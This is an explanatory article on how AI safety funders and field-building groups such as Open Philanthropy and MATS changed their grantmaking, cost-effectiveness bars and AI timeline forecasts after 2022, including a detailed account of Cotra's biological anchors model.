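# How AI safety funders and field-building organizations changed strategy after 2022

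## The organizations and what they funded before late 2022

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One branch deals with global catastrophic risks, which could kill or disempower a large share of humanity. For most of that branch's short history, a handful of private donors supplied much of the money, and a few nonprofits recruited and trained many of the people. Between late 2022 and December 2026, these funders and organizations changed what they paid for, what they argued in public and how soon they expected very capable AI. A change of strategy may reflect a changed belief about AI, or only a change in available money, politics or what donors want.

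The organizations use several names for the technology that worries them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this history, preferred the term transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on an AI's effects, even a narrow system could qualify. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, gives the example of a system that automates parts of American and Russian nuclear command and becomes the main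 cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and "short" timelines put its arrival within a few years.

### Open Philanthropy and its donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, and it was an early part of what became effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. As Karnofsky (2017) recounts in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, GiveWell opened a research arm in 2011, GiveWell Labs, that could consider giving of any kind. It partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy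 Project in 2014 and became a separate company in June 2017. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

The new company's researchers and grantmakers recommended grants, which Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor directs gifts) then paid. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, although the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the arrangement as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna and Moskovitz also held two of the five seats on the company's first board. Either the staff who researched the grants or the donors who owned the money could therefore change what Open Philanthropy funded.

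From June 2021, Open Philanthropy had two chief executives, each running one portfolio. Alexander Berger ran Global Health and Wellbeing, which covered global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, among other causes. Karnofsky kept AI, pandemics and the effort to recruit more people to safeguard the long-run future. Open Philanthropy called Karnofsky's portfolio longtermist, after the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, and later renamed it Global Catastrophic Risks. The two teams judged grants differently, as Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Berger's team judged a grant by how much health or wellbeing it would add, and expected to recognize results within about ten years. Karnofsky's team looked at how much a grant raised the probability of a good and very long-lasting future, and some premises of that work might stay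 unclear for decades.

A funder needs a cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant before making it. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy was still working out its bar for longtermist grants. Its AI staff had so little feedback from results that they had to base most strategic decisions on argument and judgment.

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million in grants across all causes in 2021, according to its *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Its AI giving had begun modestly in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky committed a large share of senior staff time to the subject and explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Few people were working on the two problems that worried him: misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and accidents in which a capable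 system pursues a badly specified goal.

His biggest reservation was whether anyone could do anything useful so early. He conceded that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". But he argued that philanthropy is at its best when it gives slow, steady support to a growing field. Even if the first research projects led nowhere, the researchers would still be there when the problem became pressing.

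### Three other organizations

80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a career, advises people who want to do good with theirs. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how its founders first focused on global poverty, then factory farming, then threats to future generations. The organization has ranked risks from AI first since 2016, when it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. It estimates that the choice of problem can multiply a person's impact more than 100 times, so moving one able graduate into a neglected field could matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy helped fund the organization with grants in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

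The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, aims to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for researchers, which it distributed through a request for proposals, a public call for applications on named subjects. Open Philanthropy added its own money to that round and supported the institute again in each of the next three years. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute far more than Musk had.

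The FTX Future Fund was the last to open, in February 2022. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including making AI safer. The fund lasted nine months, until FTX went bankrupt.

### How a grant becomes a researcher

Field-building is work that increases the number and skill of people in a field, through courses, fellowships or career advice. Open Philanthropy calls it capacity building. The theory of change for field-building (the account of how the work leads to the intended result) starts with a funder paying for a training program. The program selects promising people and gives them a mentor, an income and a first research project. Some of them then join an existing organization or found a new one, which also needs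 grants. AI risk falls only if that organization produces something that developers or governments use, such as a better way to test a dangerous model.

The program now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) grew out of funding for students' general interest in catastrophic risk. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.) In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger dates the first support to 2019, when $250,000 went to a side project of some students around the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists a December 2019 grant of exactly that size, which is probably the one he means. That grant had a broader stated purpose, which was to let two Stanford teachers expand the activities around their course, "Preventing Human Extinction". Good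 Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes another $1.5 million that the initiative received for student education in January 2021. The fellowship emerged two years after the first grant.

MATS began under its own name in late 2021. The organizers asked the mentors of an introductory AI safety course to recommend their most promising participants, interviewed those recommended, and paid the ones they chose for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. The researcher Evan Hubinger was the program's only mentor. Each participant wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original work. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

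Open Philanthropy's support for SERI MATS grew with each round. It recommended $195,000 at the start (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*), $1,008,127 for the second cohort (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*), and $2,047,268 for the third, in November 2022 (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*).

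MATS has since become a permanent program with several cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each, and it admits 4–7% of applicants. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows get 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $1,250 a week, help with housing, and $2,000 a week of computing. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. By late summer 2026, 631 researchers had taken part and had produced more than 220 papers. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to lead Apollo Research, an AI safety organization in London. Hobbhahn doubts that Apollo would exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other, and the fellowship let them watch each other work before they committed.

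It is harder to establish how much of this the grants caused. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in the field. Coefficient Giving gives a figure above 80%, and MATS's Ryan Kidd gives 80% for those who took part before 2025. These figures may differ because they count different people. But MATS rejects more than 90% of applicants, and those it accepts might well have entered the field without it. Kidd estimates that one additional fellow costs $40,800. If 80% of fellows stay in the field and none would have entered it otherwise, each additional person in the field costs about $51,000. If half of those who stay would have entered anyway, the cost is about $102,000.

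Open Philanthropy's staff knew that the number of people in the field was an imperfect guide. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey acknowledged that growing the field was "not a sure thing" as a strategy, but he valued it partly because it gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

### Policy expertise without campaigns

Open Philanthropy's model for policy work was an earlier effort, backed by foundations, to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter, later US defense secretary, and his co-authors wrote a report for it on the fate of the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped to draft the law that the two senators introduced. By 2013 the resulting program had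 dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Open Philanthropy cited this as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, but cautioned that AI does not resemble loose nuclear weapons.

Open Philanthropy's grants followed a similar pattern. It listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Most went to universities and think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center in Washington trained and advised officials, while GovAI, a group at Oxford, studied which policies would help. Scholarships and career advice helped people enter this kind of work. Very little of the money went to groups that campaigned in public.

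Karnofsky had given one reason for this restraint in 2016. He thought attempts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated press coverage, and that more of it could lead to regulation too early and make AI researchers hostile to the subject. Early regulation might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. He was even willing to support institutions that would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, if careful analysis led them to that position.

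By late 2020 the organization had added a more general argument. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it may fall below the bar for funding.

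The calculation favored research and training over campaigns for particular laws, because failed research or training would most likely have no effect. Staff had encountered uncertainty about whether work would help or harm more often in AI governance than in technical alignment.

The field in 2022 roughly matched these preferences. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' main profile of AI risk that year, estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a range from 100 to 1,500. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. Spending on reducing the worst risks was around $50 million in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. The profile recommended technical, strategy and policy research, as well as jobs putting good policies into practice.

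People with quite different expectations about AI could support such a program. Open Philanthropy has said it holds no "institutional view" on AI, and its staff and grantees often disagreed with one another. Karnofsky had said from the start that he preferred work useful in many scenarios to work that depended on a precise prediction. A fellowship makes sense to someone who expects transformative AI in 15 years or in 60, but it is a weaker investment for anyone who expects it in three, since a new researcher may need longer than that to become a senior one. From 2020, Open Philanthropy's staff tried to estimate which of these timelines was most likely.

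## Open Philanthropy's estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, 2020 to 2023

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, made its best-known estimate of when transformative AI would arrive in 2020. Karnofsky had compared transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but a change described that way is hard to forecast without a number. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half.

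Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. She asked readers not to share its graphs on social media, because the numbers were still changing and the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The organization never published an official date. Cotra thought transformative AI was as likely as not to arrive by about 2050, while Karnofsky put that date at about 2060. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, another researcher there, ignored the technical details of AI and looked at how long comparable research efforts had taken to succeed. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* summarizes the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

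Cotra's estimate had the most influence on grants because Karnofsky, who ran the AI portfolio, relied on it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he called her method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines.

### The biological anchors model

Cotra treated computation as the main limit on AI progress. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra set out to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that many.

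Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra turned to the one existing example of general intelligence, the human brain. But people can reasonably disagree about how much computation went into "training" a brain. She worked out six estimates, her biological anchors, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives the median for each.

| Anchor | What it equates with training a transformative model | Median FLOP |
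|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A network with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
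| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm.

She put 65% of her confidence in the three neural network anchors. For these, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the formula

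training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. KP^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs. Cotra based K and α on experiments with existing networks and set α at about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many examples.

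H, the effective horizon, is how much experience each training example must contain for developers to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Developers can judge a next-word prediction almost at once. If they were training a model to run a research program, they might need to see months or years of its work before they could judge it. Because H multiplies the other terms in the compute estimate, increasing it from one second to one year raises the compute needed for training about 30 million times. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

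She gave 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor because it implied too high a chance that existing systems would already be transformative. The last 10% covered the chance that all six anchors' estimates were far too low.

The other half of the model estimates how much computation developers can buy and how far it will go. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to then double about every two years until it approached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based that ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

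To combine the two halves, let R be the uncertain number of operations that training would take with 2020 algorithms. For a year t, let S be the largest budget for a training run, D the operations that one dollar buys, and A the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Then:

probability of arrival by year t = probability that R ≤ S × D × A

Suppose that in 2030 a developer can spend $5 billion on one training run, and a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the developer can afford 10²⁸ operations. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, this is equivalent to 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that 10²⁹ or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms should therefore give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose that by 2050 the budget, the operations per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms have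 each grown another 100-fold. The developer can then afford the equivalent of 10²⁹ × 100³ = 10³⁵ operations. If the forecaster sees a 50% chance that 10³⁵ or fewer would be enough, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 50%.

With Cotra's own inputs, the model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that someone could afford the computation needed for transformative AI. She thought these figures were too high as estimates of its arrival in the next few years, when a shortage of data, unfinished safety testing or regulation could still hold developers back, but too low for later decades, since researchers would have had time to find a cheaper way to build it. Her overall median was 2050. Other inputs she considered plausible moved the median to 2040 or 2090, and the chance by 2036 to between 2% and 45%.

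### Objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in late 2021. He expected developers to reach AGI by a method nobody yet knew, which would make calculations about existing neural networks irrelevant. He suspected that making GPT-3 larger would soon stop improving it. He also mentioned Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's 2020 forecast had.

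Karnofsky answered that the model was useful as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive, an argument he had set out on his blog in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If developers could afford a brute-force method by 2050, somebody would probably have used that method or a cheaper one by then. An unforeseen method could only make transformative AI arrive sooner. This argument works only if the brute-force method would succeed, which Yudkowsky thought "probably false" and Karnofsky thought "probably true". Karnofsky was also defending a weaker claim than Cotra's, since she had used the model's median as a central estimate.

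In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, and that he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. So the method did not always lead to an estimate of 30 years. But if careful readers reached such different dates from it, much of each date must have come from the reader's own judgment.

Cotra's evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and simulating that environment might take a great deal of computation that Cotra's figure leaves out.

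Another group's forecasts implied later dates than Cotra's. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into Cotra's model in place of hers and got a median of about 2090. Most of the gap came from different forecasts of spending. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every two and a half years from 2025, whereas the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. They also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost only $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023.

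The superforecasters' doubts went well beyond these inputs. With their numbers, the model still gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance by that year of a somewhat different event, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They evidently did not think affordable computation would be enough.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

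Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved all her dates forward.

| Probability of transformative AI | Cotra's date in 2020 | Cotra's date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | about 2036 | about 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her probability for 2036 alone rose from 15% to 35%.

Ajeya Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 mainly because she changed her mind about what the first transformative system would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI assistants made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Writing and testing code also gives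 quick feedback, so developers could perhaps train such an assistant with a short horizon, which in her model greatly reduces the compute needed.

Another of her reasons was that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts and developers used their chips more efficiently than she had assumed. Neural networks had also kept improving as they grew, and on some tests they had improved faster than forecasters expected.

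In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her estimate earlier, but she was "somewhat surprised" that companies had not done more to commercialize language models, and took this as a sign that the models might be less impressive than they seemed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, so her shift cannot have been a reaction to it. Her main evidence against even earlier dates soon no longer held.

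Cotra had limited confidence in her new numbers and expected them to keep changing. She listed pressures on her in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and an early date would make her own career choices look better. Readers also noticed an odd drop in the implied probability, from 3.75% a year between 2036 and 2040 to 1% a year during the 2040s. A slowdown in spending could explain some of that drop, but only if it began at about the same time.

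Cotra thought the update would make little difference in practice, although in principle it was a reason to move money from other risks, such as pandemics, to AI. Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI risk, but a shortage of people to find and assess grants held it back. The main change she expected was that she would be less shy about expressing urgency when recruiting people to AI safety.

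### Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Worldviews Contest

Cotra's original model extended the trends in hardware, algorithms and spending as if AI would have no effect on them, a gap she acknowledged in her update. But profitable AI systems attract investment in better chips and algorithms, and capable ones can do part of the research.

Davidson modeled these effects in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (January 2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, an interval people in the field call the takeoff. In his model, AI that takes over some research tasks speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. This makes larger training runs affordable, and the resulting systems take over more of the research. With this loop included, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

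The length of the takeoff matters to a funder independently of its date. With a 20-year takeoff, a foundation can wait until AI is visibly changing the economy and still have time to train researchers and support new organizations. If the takeoff lasts only two or three years, most of what the foundation pays for has to exist before the change becomes obvious.

Open Philanthropy also sought outside criticism through its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for arguments that might change its staff's views. The organization announced the winners at the end of September 2023. The FTX Future Fund had announced a separate competition with a similar name, the AI Worldview Prize, in September 2022, less than two months before FTX went bankrupt.

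### The forecasts against progress up to 2026

The world economy was nowhere near doubling every two and a half years in 2026, so Cotra's median is still untested. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares her inputs with what actually happened, drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model and on Epoch AI's data.

Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computation, but both greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. In the worked example, algorithms took 20 years to become 100 times as efficient. At the actual rate, they would take just over four years.

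Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected researchers to find it harder to improve efficiency on a broad, poorly defined task. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

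Developers had also started to train their largest models for longer, which neither forecaster had allowed for. Together, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030. The new date is still a forecast, and it relies on the original guesses about how much computation a transformative model needs. If it is right, someone who joined a training program in 2022 had eight years to become useful, rather than the 28 implied by the 2050 median.

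The critics' records are mixed too. By early 2026, large neural networks had improved far beyond the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stall, and no new method had displaced them. But his belief that AGI would come well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about the price of hardware but also mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms, which turned out to be the serious weakness.

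The effective horizon, Cotra's biggest uncertainty, is harder to check. According to METR, which tests AI models, by early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was approaching tasks that take a day. METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. Astral Codex Ten nonetheless treats METR's measurements as evidence about Cotra's horizons. If developers can teach models to do day-long tasks mostly from quick feedback, that supports her anchors that require less training compute.

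Marius Hobbhahn, the MATS alumnus who leads Apollo Research, had found another flaw a few years earlier. Cotra gave a range of possibilities for the computation that training would need, but single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident. If she had treated those rates as uncertain too, the model would have spread its probability over a wider range of dates and given very early ones more than the 8% it assigned to 2030.

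## Lost money and more involved donors at Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2024

When Cotra shortened her AI timelines in August 2022, she saw this as a reason, at least in principle, to spend more on AI. But Open Philanthropy's assets were shrinking because Dustin Moskovitz was heavily invested in Meta, whose share price fell sharply that year. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. About half of the loss had been recovered by March 2024, which left the assets about a quarter below their value at the end of 2021. Moskovitz was gradually moving money out of Meta, which reduced the risk of another such swing.

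Open Philanthropy had planned to give about twice as much in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as much by 2025. It recommended more than $650 million in 2022, a record but well short of double, and dropped its targets for 2024 and 2025. The visible cuts were in global health, where the charities that GiveWell recommends got $350 million instead of a planned $500 million. Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness bar for its health and wellbeing grants. Each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is roughly equivalent to adding a year of healthy life for every $50 spent.

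### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned together in November 2022, as FTX went bankrupt. Nick Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the businesses that had funded their work. Some grantees had made plans around grants that never arrived or that they later had to give back.

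The grants the Future Fund was expected to make mattered even more to Open Philanthropy than those it had made in its nine months. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without the fund, the total funding expected for the field fell by more than half.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from the grantees who had lost funding and supported some of them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had hired two specialists in nuclear weapons policy and expected about $10 million a year from the Future Fund for their program. According to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, the specialists had about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not replace the missing money because it had raised its bar for grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

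In November 2022, Karnofsky had also paused most new commitments to longtermist work, which covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Many more projects now needed Open Philanthropy's money, and he wanted to decide how selective to be before promising more. Open Philanthropy honored its existing commitments during the pause and made some urgent grants, mostly small ones that looked very strong. The pause lasted a month or two. When Karnofsky announced its end in January 2023, staff had been working under new guidance for about a month.

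### A higher bar for catastrophic-risk grants

*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how Karnofsky set the new bar. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first $1 million may achieve much more than its second. Karnofsky then merged the rankings and divided the combined list into tiers.

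To decide how many tiers to fund, he calculated what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years, with investments earning 5% a year after inflation. At that return, $1 billion would pay for about $80 million of grants a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50. He chose a bar that allowed spending to roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. This implies that Open Philanthropy was starting at about 4% of its capital a year, less than the 5% its investments were assumed to earn. Setting the bar higher left more money for better grants later.

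Under the new guidance, staff would fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the longtermist grant money from the previous 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have met the new bar. He still expected total longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder.

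Unlike the global health bar, Karnofsky's bar was a comparison with particular past grants, and he did not publish the list of those grants. In theory, he would have preferred to estimate how much each grant reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe per dollar, but he had seen several attempts and did not trust the results enough to act on them.

Applicants therefore had little information about Open Philanthropy's standards. One reader, who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, asked Karnofsky to publish the full ranking. The reader said uncertainty about the standards made the organization more hesitant to start longtermist projects than global health ones. Others replied that people would treat a grant's tier as a judgment of the whole organization that received it. Several grantees nonetheless offered to have their own tiers published.

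### Why a rival's exit made the next grant look better

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff also began a broader review to recommend to Tuna and Moskovitz how to divide its money in future. Until then, about 70% had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work. Staff finished the review in 2023, and Open Philanthropy published their reasoning in March 2024.

One argument was about marginal returns, meaning the good that the next dollar does. If funders support the best projects first, each additional dollar goes to a slightly weaker project. When a large funder leaves, some of the better projects lose their support, and the next dollar can go to one of those. Where Open Philanthropy lacked good data, it assumed that returns were logarithmic:

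total benefit = k × ln(F)

The benefit of one more dollar is k/F, where F is the field's total funding and k is a constant, so halving the funding doubles that benefit.

Suppose a field's total benefit is 1,000 × ln(F), where F is its annual funding in millions of dollars. At $200 million a year, the next $1 million produces about 1,000/200 = 5 units of benefit. If a funder that supplied $120 million leaves, funding falls to $80 million and the next $1 million produces about 1,000/80 = 12.5 units. A project expected to produce 6 units per $1 million was worth funding before, but now there are better uses for the money, so the remaining funder should raise its bar. The field is still much worse off, because its total benefit falls by 1,000 × ln(200/80), or about 916 units.

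Open Philanthropy applied this reasoning to the Future Fund. It had cut its forecast of the field's future funding by more than half, so it expected the next dollar to achieve more than twice as much as it had before. That estimate depends on the logarithmic assumption and on the earlier forecast of tens of billions of dollars, which Berger admitted had been very wrong.

The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets also favored catastrophic-risk work, because staff thought the value of those grants varied more. Suppose five health grants are expected to do between 10 and 12 units of good per dollar, and five catastrophic-risk grants are expected to do 2, 8, 11, 40 and 200. If the bar for funding is 10, all five health grants and three of the catastrophic-risk grants pass. Raising the bar to 13 rules out all five health grants and only one more catastrophic-risk grant. A funder that has lost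 money has to raise its bar, so it should cut more from health. But the estimates for catastrophic-risk grants were much rougher, and some of the apparent variation may have come from errors in them.

Public interest in AI after ChatGPT was harder to assess. More people were paying attention to the risks, but Open Philanthropy still saw little money from other philanthropists going toward reducing them. New laws and government safety institutes suggested that grants could now achieve more. Berger also said that rapid progress had led him to expect more transformative outcomes, which made preventing bad ones more important. Some of his colleagues had already expected such progress and changed their minds less.

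Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar and roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that passed. Staff thought this was possible because the pool of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. If $55 million of every $100 million in past grants would still pass, two years of such growth would raise that $55 million to about $124 million (55 × 1.5²). Growth was already showing signs of slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

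Another reason for the higher bar, according to Berger, was to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving during the FTX years. In January 2023, Karnofsky had attributed the higher bar to limited money and more projects to choose from.

Staffing limited how fast Open Philanthropy could make grants. Its catastrophic-risk grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff had only doubled. Spending therefore rose little in 2023, when Open Philanthropy mainly hired people. Berger (2025) later judged in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that giving about $50 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 had been too slow. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy cut its annual support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million, though it planned to maintain or increase its other health and wellbeing programs.

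In 2023, Open Philanthropy also renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". It explained that AI and biological threats could endanger many people in the near future as well as in the long term. On Cotra's 2022 timelines, most of the people transformative AI would affect first were probably already alive. Someone could therefore support the work without being a longtermist.

### Tuna and Moskovitz become more involved

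Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when its bar for grants was lower and FTX's promises made money seem abundant. After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell the building. Berger did not think this alone made the grant a mistake, because a funder whose past grants all still meet its bar after expected funding halves has probably been too cautious. He regretted staying silent when the grant came up. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, but critics mocked the building as an "effective altruist castle", which harmed people who had nothing to do with the grant. He now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look wasteful.

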